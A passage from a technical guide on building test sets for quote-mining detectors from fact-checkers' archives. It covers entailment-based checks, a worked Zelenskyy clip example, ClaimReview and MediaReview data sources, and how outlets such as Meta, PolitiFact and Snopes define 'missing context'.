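# Building quote-mining test sets from fact-checkers' "missing context" ratings

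## What a quote-mining test case is

Quote mining is the use of a genuine quotation or clip, without its context, to suggest something the full source does not support. It is also called contextomy, a word the journalist Milton Mayer coined for the truncated Talmud passages that Julius Streicher printed in the Nazi weekly *Der Stürmer*. Quote mining occurs in politics, film advertising and arguments about science. Fact-checkers, the journalists who examine circulating claims and publish verdicts on them, regularly deal with it. Many assign a rating from their outlet's own list, and they often rate quote mining "missing context" or "out of context".

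Fact-checkers' archives contain documented cases of misleading excerpts. Developers can turn these into a test set, a collection of examples with known answers, to measure how often detection software is right. What each example must contain depends on how quote mining differs from other kinds of false quotation.

### Genuine words, false impression

In April 1817 John Adams wrote to Thomas Jefferson that he had often been about to exclaim that this would be the best possible world "if there were no Religion in it". He then rejected the thought, writing that without religion the world would be "Hell". Opponents of religion quote the exclamation alone, so Adams's own words give the reverse of what he meant. The quotation is listed first in *Familiar Contextomies*, a catalogue on Fallacy Files, a website about logical fallacies.

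The definition does not depend on motive. Bill Gates said in a 2010 talk that better vaccines and health care could "lower" the world's population figure by 10 or 15 percent. He meant population growth, but some people have used the remark to accuse him of wanting a billion deaths. Fallacy Files counts this as a contextomy, though it grants that Gates should have spoken more clearly and that some people who misread him may have been honestly confused. Test set builders can therefore compare the excerpt with its source without having to prove bad faith.

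Four other things look like quote mining and need different checks.

A fabricated quote has no source, so there is no surrounding passage to restore. For example, Clarence Darrow supposedly said at the 1925 Scopes trial that teaching a single theory of origins is bigotry. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* lists the remark as "bogus". It is not in the trial transcript and first appeared in print in the late 1970s.

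In a misattributed quote, real words are credited to the wrong person. People credit Voltaire with the promise to defend to the death your right to speak, but Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote the line in a 1906 book about him. The original passage may still support the quoter's point.

Comparing a quotation with its source letter by letter reveals altered words, without any need to interpret either text. Promoters of the television series *Lost* quoted *Vanity Fair* as calling it the most addictively awesome show of all time. The magazine had put "confusing, asinine, ridiculous" before the praise, and the promoters cut those words without marking the omission.

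The last look-alike is a genuine recording presented as a different event, such as footage of an old flood that circulates as this morning's. The recording can be complete and still deceive viewers, because the caption gives a false date or place. An earlier copy of the footage exposes the false caption. "Out of context" also naturally describes this kind of case, so builders who search for that phrase will often find it.

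A real case can combine quote mining with splicing. In one widely circulated quotation, Ben Bradlee, then editor of *The Washington Post*, says "To hell with the news!" and then that his paper does not print the truth. Fallacy Files shows that in the first half Bradlee was warning what would follow if an editor talked like that, and that the second half comes from a different time and place. It classifies the whole quotation as a contextomy. For a test set, it would be safer to keep only the first half, because a system could detect the splice without understanding any context.

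### What a detector does

A detector, the system under test, receives an excerpt and must classify it as distorting or not. To do this, it has to determine whether one text supports another, which language-processing researchers call textual entailment. A text entails a statement if a person who read the text and took it as true would conclude that the statement is very probably true. Systems for this task usually classify the text as supporting the statement, contradicting it, or leaving it open.

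For quote mining, the statement is the implied claim, which is what the excerpt, with its caption or framing, leads an audience to believe. This claim must be about the speaker. For Adams's letter, the statement to test is "Adams thought the world would be better without religion," not "The world would be better without religion."

The detector checks twice whether the excerpt supports the implied claim, first with the excerpt alone and then with the excerpt in its full source. It flags the excerpt if only the first check finds support. Both checks are necessary, as the possible combinations of results show.

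| Excerpt read alone | Excerpt read in the full source | What the case is |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Does not support it | Distorting excerpt: flag |
| Supports the claim | Supports it | Faithful excerpt: do not flag |
| Does not support the claim | Does not support it | Unsupported claim, but not quote mining: the caption does the work |
| Does not support the claim | Supports it | Sound claim with a badly chosen excerpt |

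Restoring a quote's context can remove its support for a claim without contradicting the claim. In January 2012 Mitt Romney, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, told an audience in Nashua, New Hampshire, "I like being able to fire people who provide services to me". His rival Jon Huntsman told voters that Romney "enjoys firing people". *Jon Huntsman accuses Mitt Romney of enjoying firing people* (Jacobson, 2012), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, established that Romney was talking about changing health insurers. The full passage has no bearing on whether he liked dismissing employees, whereas Adams's letter contradicts the claim that people quote it to support. A detector that looked only for contradictions would therefore catch the Adams excerpt but miss the Romney one.

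### The record, filled in

A test case is a record with six fields: the excerpt, its framing, the implied claim, the full source, the excerpt's position in that source, and a label. One well-documented case can fill all six.

On 24 February 2023, Ian Pannell of ABC News asked the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, about polls that showed declining American support for aid. FactCheck.org printed the whole answer, in the interpreter's English, in *Social Media Posts Misrepresent Zelenskyy’s Remarks on U.S. Military Involvement*. Zelenskyy thanked the American people, then said that if aid dwindled and Ukraine lost, Russia would enter the Baltic states, which belong to NATO, "and then" the United States would have to send its own sons and daughters to fight. The clip that spread online starts mid-sentence, just after "and then", and so omits the condition.

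| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Excerpt | An 18-second clip with an interpreter's voice: "The U.S. will have to send their sons and daughters", just as Ukraine sends its own; "they will have to fight because it's NATO that we're talking about"; they "will be dying — God forbid, because it's a horrible thing" |
| Framing | A Twitter caption: "In the end Ukraine needs Americans to help fight on the ground war", followed by a shortened version of the quotation |
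| Implied claim | Zelenskyy said that the United States will have to send its soldiers to fight in Ukraine's present war |
| Full source | The press conference of 24 February 2023, about two hours long, in *The Telegraph*'s recording with English interpretation |
| Position | From 1:40:10 in that recording; the condition comes immediately before, in the same sentence |
| Label | Distorting |

The caption comes from KG (2023), writing for the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts. The clip's starting point and length come from StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site.

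An inexact excerpt can spoil a test case. KG transcribes the clip with the words "its a nature that we are talking about" where the interpreter says "it's NATO", which removes the clip's only remaining clue to the missing condition. Fact-checkers also differ on another word. Full Fact's *Zelenskyy did not say the US will have to send their sons* (2025) quotes the interpreter as saying that Ukraine is sending "their" sons and daughters, while FactCheck.org prints "[our]", evidently as a correction. Builders do better to transcribe the clip themselves than to copy a fact-checker's version.

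Without the framing, a builder can only guess at the implied claim from the quoted words. The Romney remark had at least two false readings. Weigel (2012), in *I Like Being Able to Fire People*, written for Slate on the day of the speech, took Romney to be talking about cutting deadweight from government. Weigel had seen only the Democratic National Committee's clip. Huntsman's audience heard about a boss who enjoys sacking workers. Texas governor Rick Perry offered supporters a ringtone that repeated "I like being able to fire people", as Espo and Hunt (2012) reported for the Associated Press in *Fire whom?*.

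If the record has no implied claim, entailment cannot be tested, and a badly worded claim can be nearly as harmful. The American congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene told a conservative conference in March 2023 that Zelenskyy wants America's "sons and daughters to go die in Ukraine". Czopek (2023), in *Marjorie Taylor Greene distorts Zelenskyy’s comments about sending US troops to war*, rated that False for PolitiFact. Even when read alone, the clip does not support Greene's version, because Zelenskyy's "God forbid" shows that he is not expressing a wish. A builder who copied her sentence into the record would have an unsupported paraphrase, which is the third row of the table of combinations, with the label for the first row.

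Even the claim in the filled record is open to argument. In the clip, the speaker never says where the Americans would fight, and the mention of NATO suggests somewhere other than Ukraine. A strict reader could therefore answer "leaves it open" at the first judgement, and the detector would flag nothing. But the speaker says "will have to" without conditions and compares the Americans with Ukrainians now at the front, and most people would take both to refer to the present war. The label "distorting" is defensible, but it depends on how an ordinary audience would understand the clip, so a builder should record that reasoning.

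The full source makes the second judgement possible. A paragraph quoted in a fact-check is a weak substitute, because the fact-checker has already picked out the sentences that matter, while a detector in real use would have to find them in two hours of talk. For the Romney case, a search found no complete transcript or recording. Jacobson lists an "excerpt from speech" among his sources, and CNN (2012) broadcast only a few sentences around the remark. CNN's rush transcript also differs from Jacobson's wording, with "if you don't like what you do" where Jacobson has "what they do". Several full recordings of the Zelenskyy press conference exist, including one from his own office.

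If a test case leaves out the position, a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the detector may have misread the decisive sentence or never reached it. The test case must also identify the recording the position refers to. KG places Zelenskyy's remarks about an attack on NATO states at 1:39:36 in *The Telegraph*'s video and at 1:40:05 in Reuters's. StopFake gives 1:40:10 for *The Telegraph*'s copy, which probably marks the first word of the clip, half a minute later in the same answer.

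As for the label, without it there is no right answer to score against.

In the running example, Zelenskyy spoke Ukrainian, so the "genuine quotation" is an interpreter's English. Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking organisation, blames incorrect translations for the misleading impression, but most of the other fact-checks do not. The comparison between excerpt and source holds up fairly well whether or not the translation was wrong, because the clip and the sentence around it come from the same stretch of one interpreter's speech. The record should still note the original language, so that someone who reads Ukrainian can check the translation.

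### Why builders turn to fact-check archives

An archive holds misleading cuts that people really made and shared, whereas test cases made by cutting up honest speeches reflect what the builder imagines a misleading cut to look like. The post with the caption quoted in the record had 744,400 views when KG wrote about it. Dale (2023), in *US politician repeats false claim that Zelensky said Americans will have to fight in Ukraine*, reported for CNN that the clip had millions of views on Twitter, and Full Fact found it circulating again in March 2025.

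The archive also saves labour because a professional has already looked for the context. FactCheck.org set the relevant part of Zelenskyy's answer in bold, quoted posters' captions, and listed two full recordings among its sources. That covers most of the record before the builder opens a video. Some outlets also publish their verdicts in the machine-readable formats ClaimReview and, for images, video and audio, MediaReview. A search for a published test set built specifically from "missing context" ratings found none, though one may exist under another description.

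Fact-checkers label the same distortion differently, so a search for one phrase misses most of the coverage. Newschecker rated one Zelenskyy clip "Missing Context", *Zelenskyy Did NOT Say US Should Send Its Sons, Daughters To War* (Ford, 2023) labelled it "Clipped Quote", KG rated it false, and Mimikama rated it misleading. Ratings also apply to what somebody claimed about a remark rather than to the remark itself. PolitiFact rated Huntsman's version of the Romney quotation Mostly False, while *Mitt Romney said he likes to fire people, said Delaware governor* (Holan, 2012) rated another politician's version False. The full source may have disappeared or may never have been public. Labels can be wrong, and archives of misleading posts contain few of the faithful excerpts that a detector must learn not to flag. Ten fact-checks of one clip make only one test case, so the test set stays small.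 A detector with web access can also search for Zelenskyy's words, find any of those ten articles, and copy the verdict without comparing the clip to its source.

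## Fact-check archives and how to search them

A program cannot easily extract the claim and verdict from the prose of a fact-check article. ClaimReview is a short block of code in the article's web page that gives the claim, the claimant, the date and the rating in separate labelled fields. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research group at Duke University, created the format with Google and fact-checkers about ten years ago. A companion format, MediaReview, does the same for checks of images, video and audio. Most of the archives that a program can search are collections of these records.

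### What the records contain

Google's instructions for publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, require only a few fields. Ryan (2024), in *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?*, lists the fields in Duke's collection and warns that some records are missing some of them. These fields matter most for finding quote mining.

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | A short summary of the checked claim, ideally under 75 characters | Required |
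| url | The address of the fact-check article | Required |
| alternateName | The rating in words | Required, but free text |
| ratingValue | The rating as a number | Optional, on each outlet's own scale |
| ratingExplanation | One or two sentences of reasons for the rating | Optional, and not among the properties that Google supports |
| itemReviewed.author | The person or group that made the claim | Optional |
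| appearance, firstAppearance | Addresses of posts or pages that carried the claim | Optional, and usually empty |
| mediaAuthenticityCategory (MediaReview only) | A judgement on the image, video or audio | Chosen from six fixed values |

In a case of quote mining, the author field names the person who misused the quotation. When PolitiFact checked Marjorie Taylor Greene's version of Zelenskyy's remark, the claimant was Greene, so a search for Zelenskyy as claimant would not find the article. Builders should search claimReviewed for the quoted speaker's name instead.

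The claimReviewed field also doesn't contain the excerpt itself, except by chance. At best, it can serve as a first draft of the implied claim. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) gathered several hundred thousand ClaimReview records to build a test set for automated fact-checking, and found that the claim text is often an incomplete sentence, opens with padding such as "Social media posts claiming", or reveals the verdict. If a builder copies text that reveals the verdict into a test case, the detector could get the answer from it.

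The rating in alternateName can be a label such as "Half True" or a whole sentence, such as Google's example, "Mostly true in the specifics, although the overall claim is somewhat misleading". An exact match on "missing context" will therefore miss many records that word the same judgement differently. The number in ratingValue is even less useful. Ryan explains that outlets with a numerical scale leave it blank for ratings that are not on the scale, and that outlets without one always leave it blank. "Missing context" is hard to place on a scale from true to false, so filtering by number risks losing the relevant records.

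One of MediaReview's six values, *DecontextualizedContent*, means "missing context". Schema.org, which publishes the format, defines it to include quote mining ("sharing brief clips from a longer video to mislead viewers") as well as genuine footage with a wrong date or place. Another value, *EditedOrCroppedContent*, applies to a video from which someone has cut large portions. Two fact-checkers could reasonably file the same clipped speech under different values, and one fact-checker could choose both, since schema.org does not treat them as exclusive. Anyone building a test set should collect items filed under either value and sort them by hand.

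Few sites use MediaReview. In Google's web index, *mediaAuthenticityCategory* appeared on fewer than 1,000 domains in May 2026, while *claimReviewed* appeared on between 1,000 and 10,000 in August. Searching MediaReview can add cases, but most have to come from ClaimReview.

### Where to get them

Duke's Fact-Check Insights is the most convenient starting point, because a builder can download the whole collection and search every field. It held more than 200,000 records in June 2024. Academics, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers can apply for access, and according to Ryan the lab generally approves applications within a week. The lab includes only outlets that qualify for its own database, but otherwise leaves most records as the fact-checkers submitted them. It tries to remove duplicates. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Researchers mine Fact-Check Insights data to explore many facets of misinfo*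 mentions a user who reviewed the data and suggested ways to reduce duplication further and fill gaps. The data is available as CSV or JSON, and JSON is the better choice because the CSV version cuts off the list of appearances after fifteen.

Google's search tools are suited to lookups. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* describes an interface that lets programs get the same results as Fact Check Explorer, the company's public search page for fact-checks. Developers need to set up their own key to use it. Queries can be text or images, and an image helps when a builder has a frame from a clip but no transcript. The Explorer page shows only results in the browser's language unless the user changes the setting. Adding "site:politifact.com" to a query limits the results to PolitiFact.

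Data Commons, a public data project whose fact-check section Google supports, offers two files that anyone can download without applying for access. The first is a research dataset of older records. According to Data Commons' *FAQ*, the dataset's first release drew on five publishers (FactCheck.org, Snopes, PolitiFact, *The Washington Post* and *The Weekly Standard*). The dataset does not represent all the ClaimReview on the web and has no fixed update schedule. The second file is a feed that the project says it updates daily, but it contains only records that fact-checkers created with Google's own markup tool or the matching programming interface. Data Commons' *Download Fact Check Data* places both compilations under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit, which helps a builder who wants to publish the finished test set. The licence does not cover the articles, which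 are not in the files.

Every search method requires visiting the outlets' own sites, because the records leave out the article text, where a fact-checker usually quotes the missing passage and links to the recording. Outlets also correct their records after publication. Rothermel and colleagues downloaded each record again from the publisher where they could, and preferred that copy to the ones from Google and Data Commons.

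ClaimsKG, a database hosted by the German social science institute GESIS, already holds about 74,000 claims collected from fact-checkers' sites, including 22,351 from PolitiFact. It includes article titles, which Duke's list of fields lacks. It also converts each outlet's ratings to a common set, which helps with counting false claims. A quote-mining search needs the ratings' original wording, however, because a common label could merge "clipped quote" with other partly wrong claims.

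### Running the search

A builder can start with the rating by searching alternateName for "context" in lower case, which matches "missing context", "out of context", "lacks context" and "needs context". "Clipped", "edited" and "misleading" are also worth searching for.

This step alone would miss the fact-checks that rated the Zelenskyy clip or the Romney quotation False or Mostly False. It would find Mimikama's "misleading" rating, but also many unrelated articles.

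The same filter also returns articles unrelated to quote mining, such as those about old flood footage presented with a new date. A correct unemployment figure given without last year's figure also counts as "missing context", but it contains no quotation to compare with a full speech.

The second step is therefore to search the titles and the claimReviewed and ratingExplanation fields for phrases that describe the cutting, such as "out of context", "clipped", "full video" and "selectively edited". Builders using Duke's files must fetch the titles from the article pages or make do with the words in the web addresses.

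None of those four phrases appears in the titles of seven of the articles about the Zelenskyy and Romney quotations, which came from FactCheck.org, Full Fact, CNN, Ford and PolitiFact (three articles). Two titles contain "did not say", one "misrepresent" and one "distorts", so these words belong in the search as well. CNN's title has "repeats false claim that Zelensky said", and one of PolitiFact's has only "said". The last, "Jon Huntsman accuses Mitt Romney of enjoying firing people", has no wording that a general search could use. Seven titles about two quotations are a tiny sample, but they show that a list of phrases drawn up in advance will miss some relevant articles.

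Broader search phrases require more reading. A search for "did not say" also returns articles about fabricated quotes. A search for "out of context" returns articles about politicians who complained that a reporter had quoted them out of context, including some whom the reporter had quoted fairly. The fair quotations are worth keeping because a test set also needs faithful excerpts.

Once a case turns up, the builder should run a third search using the speaker's name and a few of the quoted words, such as "Zelenskyy" with "sons and daughters". This will find other outlets' articles on the same clip, including ones that the general phrases missed, so that the builder can group all the coverage under one test case. Spelling matters, since CNN writes "Zelensky". One outlet may also link to a full recording that another leaves out.

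Someone then has to read each candidate article and check that the words or footage are genuine, that the excerpt comes from one identifiable speech, interview or document, and that the same source contains the context that changes its meaning. The last check removes most of the flood videos and bare statistics. A reader who notes the reason for each rejection can later tell whether a search phrase was worth including.

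English accounts for 39.0 percent of the claims that Rothermel and colleagues released, Spanish for 10.9 percent and Hindi for 5.8 percent. Their selection does not mirror the whole archive, but it suggests that an English phrase list misses most of the world's fact-checks. A builder can translate the phrases and find readers for each language, or restrict the test set to English and say so.

We found no published figures on how many quote-mining cases such a procedure catches. Builders can estimate this by reading a random sample of records, chosen without regard to rating or phrases, and checking how many of the quote-mining cases in it their search had caught. The sample has to be large. If one record in a hundred concerned quote mining, 1,000 records would yield about ten cases, enough to expose a search that misses half of them but too few to measure its success rate precisely.

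### How many records survive collection

A record in an archive does not guarantee a usable article. The best measurements come from Rothermel and colleagues, who built their test set with an automated pipeline and counted what each stage removed. The early stages would be the same for anyone working from ClaimReview, although the team was not looking specifically for quote mining.

They found about 398,000 reviews published between the start of 2016 and the end of March 2026, and discarded 1,200 of them (0.3 percent) because the claim was listed with a date after the fact-check. They then identified 848 publishers and kept only members of the International Fact-Checking Network or the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. This removed about 64,000 reviews (16 percent) and left 335,000.

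When the pipeline then fetched the articles, it could not reach 8,800 of them (4.2 percent, according to the researchers) and discarded another 7,300 (3.5 percent) as unrealistically short. About 208,000 reviews remained.

The loss at this stage was between 7 and 8 percent of the articles the researchers tried to fetch, although the total fell by 38 percent, from 335,000 to 208,000. The two groups of discarded articles come to only about 16,000. Most of the other 111,000 or so were never processed, because the researchers already had enough data. The researchers' percentages also imply a base of roughly 209,000 reviews, not 335,000.

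At that rate, a builder with 200 promising candidates would lose about 15 articles, few enough to look up by hand in a web archive. Finding the original posts is much harder, and the pipeline lost far more at that step.

The publisher check deserves more thought than the scraping. It guards against unreliable verdicts in a large automated collection, where nobody rereads them. The builder of a quote-mining set compares each excerpt with its source anyway, so an article from a non-member publisher can still lead to a sound case if the recording is available. Filtering only by current membership could also exclude the growing number of respectable outlets that have closed.

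### A shrinking supply

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, which paid professionals to rate posts on its platforms. Many outlets depend on the programme, which continued in other countries. Nearly 160 projects took part in early 2025, about a third of those active worldwide, according to the Duke lab's yearly census. Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census* that 10 fact-checking projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The total fell from 464 in 2024 to 437 on 1 June 2026.

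Some of the losses affect sources that builders would want to use. Logically Facts, which preserved the caption in the Zelenskyy record, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler left in July 2025. Tobitt (2026) reported in Press Gazette, in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, that Full Fact lost more than £1 million a year in Google funding, including £92,478 for work on structured data. Full Fact cut 11 posts and told Tobitt that it was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier. In Australia, AAP FactCheck's contract with Meta runs out at the end of 2026, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) doubted that the service would continue after that.

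In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop using the ClaimReview format in its search results, where it had shown the claim and the verdict beneath a link. The company said that few searches used the feature and that other uses of the data would not change. Full Fact complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that fact-checkers had received no warning. Bill Adair, who directs the Duke lab, told Poynter (2025) that fact-checkers should keep tagging their work regardless. However, fact-checkers now gain less from doing so, and in September 2025 Google also removed ClaimReview from the tool publishers used to test their code for errors. Both changes could leave future archives with fewer records and more mistakes.

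The number of new records has fallen, but the cause is uncertain. Duke counted about 40,500 articles with ClaimReview in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025. Google's June 2025 announcement came too late to explain that decline. Rothermel and colleagues found that volume rose until the first quarter of 2025 and fell afterwards. From June 2025 onwards, a falling count could mean that outlets are publishing fewer fact-checks or tagging fewer of them, and the records alone don't show which. If an outlet's records thin out after mid-2025, a builder can check its website to see whether it still fact-checks quotations.

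Public evidence suggests that the main access routes are still open in late 2026. Google still documented the search interface in August, although the version number, v1alpha1, marks it as an early release that Google could change. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, a repost of a 2025 report, says Google will keep Fact Check Explorer running. In June 2024, Duke said that Fact-Check Insights was updated daily, but a search found no later confirmation.

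It is harder to tell whether the Data Commons feed is still maintained. The project's fact-check page was online in June 2026, but its newest post was Data Commons (2019), a March announcement about the feed. The feed may still be updated daily, as promised, or work on it may have stopped. The quickest way to check is to download the feed and look at the date of its newest record.

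## What "missing context" means at different fact-checkers

Fact-checkers often describe the same distortion in different words. Nieman Lab's *Is this video “missing context,” “transformed,” or “edited”?* (2020) reports that Bill Adair and Joel Luther of the Duke lab found fact-checkers had tagged a misleading video of Joe Biden as "out of context", "decontextualized", "deceptively edited", "distorted" and "false". They used the example to argue for MediaReview, which was still a draft.

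The "missing context" rating may be applied to a clipped speech, a one-sided statistic or an old photograph, depending on who assigned it and when. Test-set builders therefore need to check an outlet's definitions before deciding which of its ratings to collect.

### Meta's rating

Meta writes the rating definitions for its fact-checking programme, and the fact-checkers apply them independently to public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Many outlets have taken part, so Meta's terms have probably influenced ratings across the archives.

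Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024), a post is Missing Context if it implies a false claim without directly stating it. The definition covers:

- an unaltered clip or excerpt that distorts the meaning of the original
- a report that repeats somebody else's false claim without questioning it, such as a television interview in which the host lets the claim pass
- data or statistics that imply a false conclusion, such as a correlation presented as proof of a cause

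Only the clips and excerpts are clearly quote mining. The statistics are worth checking before a builder discards them, because one of Meta's examples is selectively using a study's data to imply a conclusion the study did not reach. If the post quotes the study, the study is a full source and the case may qualify as quote mining.

Meta gives two examples of distorting excerpts. In one, a video shows protesters chanting that they are peaceful, but a fuller version shows them instigating violence. This would make a good test case. The other combines genuine excerpts from a speech in a way that changes its meaning without reversing it. It is less useful because it is a splice, like the Bradlee quotation.

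Meta gives other ratings to some posts that look like Missing Context cases. Altered covers spliced media, as well as recordings edited to reverse the speaker's meaning by removing or reordering words, such as by cutting "not" from "I will not do X". False covers genuine footage offered as proof of an unrelated event, so the old flood videos that clutter a search for "context" should be rated False. This makes Meta's Missing Context a cleaner category than its name suggests.

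The boundary between Altered and Missing Context is less clear. John Adams's exclamation about religion reverses his meaning when quoted without his next words. That omission sounds like Altered, but Meta also states that Altered does not include excerpts. The most workable reading is that Altered applies when someone has cut words from inside a passage, and Missing Context applies when the passage is continuous but starts too late or stops too early. Fact-checkers could still disagree, so anyone building a test set should search both ratings.

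### The exclusion of politicians

Meta's definition of Missing Context excludes "clips of authentic politician speech", whether video or quoted text. The exclusion depends on who is speaking in the clip, not on who posts it.

This is a large gap for quote mining. Romney and Zelenskyy are both politicians, so if someone had posted either man's words without a caption, a fact-checker following the 2024 rules could not have rated the post Missing Context.

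A caption may bring the post under another rating, though it isn't obvious which. The caption on the Zelenskyy clip stated the false claim that Ukraine needs Americans to fight, rather than only implying it, but neither False nor Partly False fits well. Meta reserves False for claims that could not be an interpretation of something someone actually said, and the caption is an interpretation of Zelenskyy's words, although a bad one. Partly False is mainly for wrong figures, posts that mix true and false claims, and opinions based on false information.

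Fact-checkers can still write about such a clip on their own sites and rate it in their own terms. But a test set built only from Missing Context ratings that follow Meta's current rules will have few politicians among its speakers. A detector that does well on it might do worse on political speeches, which tend to contain more conditions and hypothetical remarks than protest chants.

### How the rating has changed

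Meta, then called Facebook, introduced the Missing Context and Altered ratings in August 2020. Poynter (2020) reported the announcement's example of Missing Context, a video edited to change a political official's "I would support this initiative if …" to "I support this initiative". The Zelenskyy clip also misleads by dropping a condition.

Under the 2024 rules, this example probably belongs elsewhere. To turn the first sentence into the second, an editor has to cut inside the statement, removing "would" as well as the condition. A fact-checker who thinks this reverses the official's meaning would choose Altered. If the fact-checker thinks it only changes the meaning, the exclusion of politicians would still apply, unless the official falls outside Meta's separate definition of a politician.

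A Facebook spokesperson told Poynter in 2020 that politicians' statements were exempt from the programme. The exemption seems to have covered only politicians' own claims, since the company gave other people's distortions of an official's words as an example of what fact-checkers could rate. By May 2024 the exemption also covered such distortions, at least for the Missing Context rating.

Rappler, a news site in the Philippines that took part in the programme, reported another example from the launch, in which a post claims that the government has "zeroed out" a programme's funding when it has only reduced it. The example involves no quotation, so the rating covered more than quote-mining from the start. It also no longer fits the rating's definition well, because the post states its false claim directly.

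The launch date also limits what a search for "Missing Context" can find. Facebook introduced the new ratings in the United States on 11 August 2020 and planned to offer them to partners elsewhere in the following weeks. Before that, according to Rappler, its ratings for misleading posts were False, Partly False and False Headline, so a fact-checker who rated a distorting excerpt for Facebook in 2019 had to use one of those. Builders should record the date of each rating, because "Missing Context" may reflect different rules in 2020 and 2025.

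### MediaReview's version

MediaReview uses the same phrase more broadly. Its "missing context" value, *DecontextualizedContent*, includes genuine footage from another time or place, which Meta classes as False, and video with an altered transcript. *New Media Types*, a document from the format's testing phase, adds satire that someone reshares without making clear that it is satire.

Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022) analysed the first 1,156 entries, which 43 outlets in 22 countries had made by 1 February 2022. Fact-checkers chose Missing Context for 56 percent of them, about 650. The lab had expected deepfakes to be an imminent threat but found mostly genuine media presented inaccurately.

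The lab did not report how many of the 650 were shortened clips, but most of the 650 are probably not quote mining. The collection includes still images, which have no missing sentences to restore, and the definition gives a wrong time or place as the common tactic for these. For recordings, the definition lists wrong dates and locations as well as brief clips, with no indication of which is more common. A builder could check this for a particular collection by reading 50 or 100 of its entries.

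A continuous excerpt such as the Zelenskyy clip fits "missing context" better than the competing value, *EditedOrCroppedContent*. The clip leaves out nearly all of a two-hour press conference, but if that counted as editing out large portions, every excerpt would be an edited video and the mention of brief clips would have no purpose.

A thorough search also includes videos rated "original", because a video can be both original and missing context. A fact-checker who saw no sign of editing might choose only "original" for an uncut passage from a speech. Fact-checkers used that value for 20 percent of the first entries, and many of those were unedited videos of people making false claims.

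Written quotations have no clear place in MediaReview. Its definition for images that contain text covers a wrong time or place for the image and inaccurate text in it. A picture of Adams beside an exclamation he really wrote has neither problem. Builders who want written quotations would need ClaimReview for them.

In the most useful part of the original design, Adair and Luther proposed that fact-checkers rate a video in MediaReview and then rate each claim in it separately in ClaimReview. As Nieman Lab explained, the slowed-down video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi would get "Transformed" for the media and "False" for the claim that she was drunk. The Zelenskyy clip would get "missing context" for the media and "false" for the claim that he said Americans must fight in Ukraine. A clip with both of these last ratings would be a strong candidate for a test case.

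### PolitiFact and Snopes

PolitiFact rates the accuracy of statements on a six-rating scale from True to Pants on Fire. A Half True statement is correct in part, but it omits important details or "takes things out of context". A Mostly False statement has some truth in it but leaves out facts so important that they would change a reader's impression.

PolitiFact rated all three politicians' versions of the Romney and Zelenskyy remarks Mostly False or False, although these definitions suggest that quote mining belongs under Half True. This is probably because the politicians paraphrased. PolitiFact was judging a statement such as "Romney enjoys firing people", which is wrong, rather than whether the quotation was genuine. Three ratings can't establish a pattern, but they show that a search limited to Half True would miss good cases.

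PolitiFact has also changed its definitions. In an early guide to its scale, it described a Half True statement as "accurate", but it now uses "partially accurate". An accurate but incomplete statement fits the old wording better than the new.

PolitiFact's Mostly False rating used to be called Barely True. Selby explained the change for PolitiFact Texas by quoting readers who had complained that "barely true" still means true. PolitiFact Texas relabelled its earlier articles, so they now show the new name. Older copies would have the old one, so anyone combining collections should treat the two names as one rating.

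Snopes prints a claim at the top of each article and rates it. According to Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings*, the rating evaluates the claim's specific wording, so that wording can determine which rating a case of quote mining receives. Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes* lists 12 ratings, including "mixture", "miscaptioned", "misattributed" and "correct attribution", but not "missing context".

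Snopes may rate a quotation "correct attribution" even when it misrepresents the speaker's view, depending on how the claim is worded. If the claim is "Adams wrote that this would be the best possible world without religion", the rating would look like approval because Adams did write it, though the article might explain that he rejected the thought. If the claim is "Adams thought the world would be better without religion", the same article would more naturally get "false". A builder should therefore include "correct attribution" in the search and read the articles behind it.

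| Outlet or format | Label | What it covers | Does a distorting excerpt belong here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Missing Context | Unaltered excerpts that distort the original, unquestioned false claims by others, misleading statistics | Yes, unless the speaker is a politician |
| Meta | Altered | Manipulated or synthetic media, splices, cuts that reverse a speaker's meaning | Only if someone cut words from inside the passage |
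| Meta | False | Baseless claims, fake quotes, genuine footage of an unrelated event | Perhaps, if the caption states the false claim |
| MediaReview | Missing context | Unaltered media with a wrong date or place, brief clips, altered transcripts | Yes, for video and audio |
| MediaReview | Edited or cropped | Rearranged or combined recordings, large portions removed | Only if there are cuts inside the clip |
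| PolitiFact | Half True | Partially accurate statements that omit details or take things out of context | Yes by definition, but not in the Romney or Zelenskyy cases |
| PolitiFact | Mostly False, False | Statements that ignore critical facts, inaccurate statements | Often, if the politician paraphrased the quotation |
| Snopes | Correct attribution | Judging by its name, quotations credited to the right person | Perhaps, if the claim contains only the quotation |

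Builders who use other outlets should add a row for each one. AFP, the French news agency, is a sensible place to start because it supplied 24.8 percent of the claims Rothermel and colleagues released, while every other organisation supplied less than 6 percent. Reuters, USA Today and Full Fact also need checking.

### Converting ratings to a common scale

Researchers who combine ratings from many outlets usually convert them to a short common list. This makes the ratings easier to count, but it can hide the quote mining.

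The simplest conversion is a lookup table that assigns each rating to a class. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets that do this. WatClaimCheck reduces the ratings of eight fact-checkers to three classes (true, false, and partially true or false). It would put "missing context" in the third class, together with wrong figures and half-right predictions. MCFEND, a Chinese dataset, reduces ratings to real and fake, which leaves no good place for a real quotation that deceives people.

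A lookup table would split the four ratings of the Zelenskyy clip between classes. "Missing Context" and "misleading" would go in the middle class and "false" in the false class. "Clipped Quote", the most informative of the four, would need its own rule, and someone who hadn't seen that label when writing the table would not have included one.

#### FACTors

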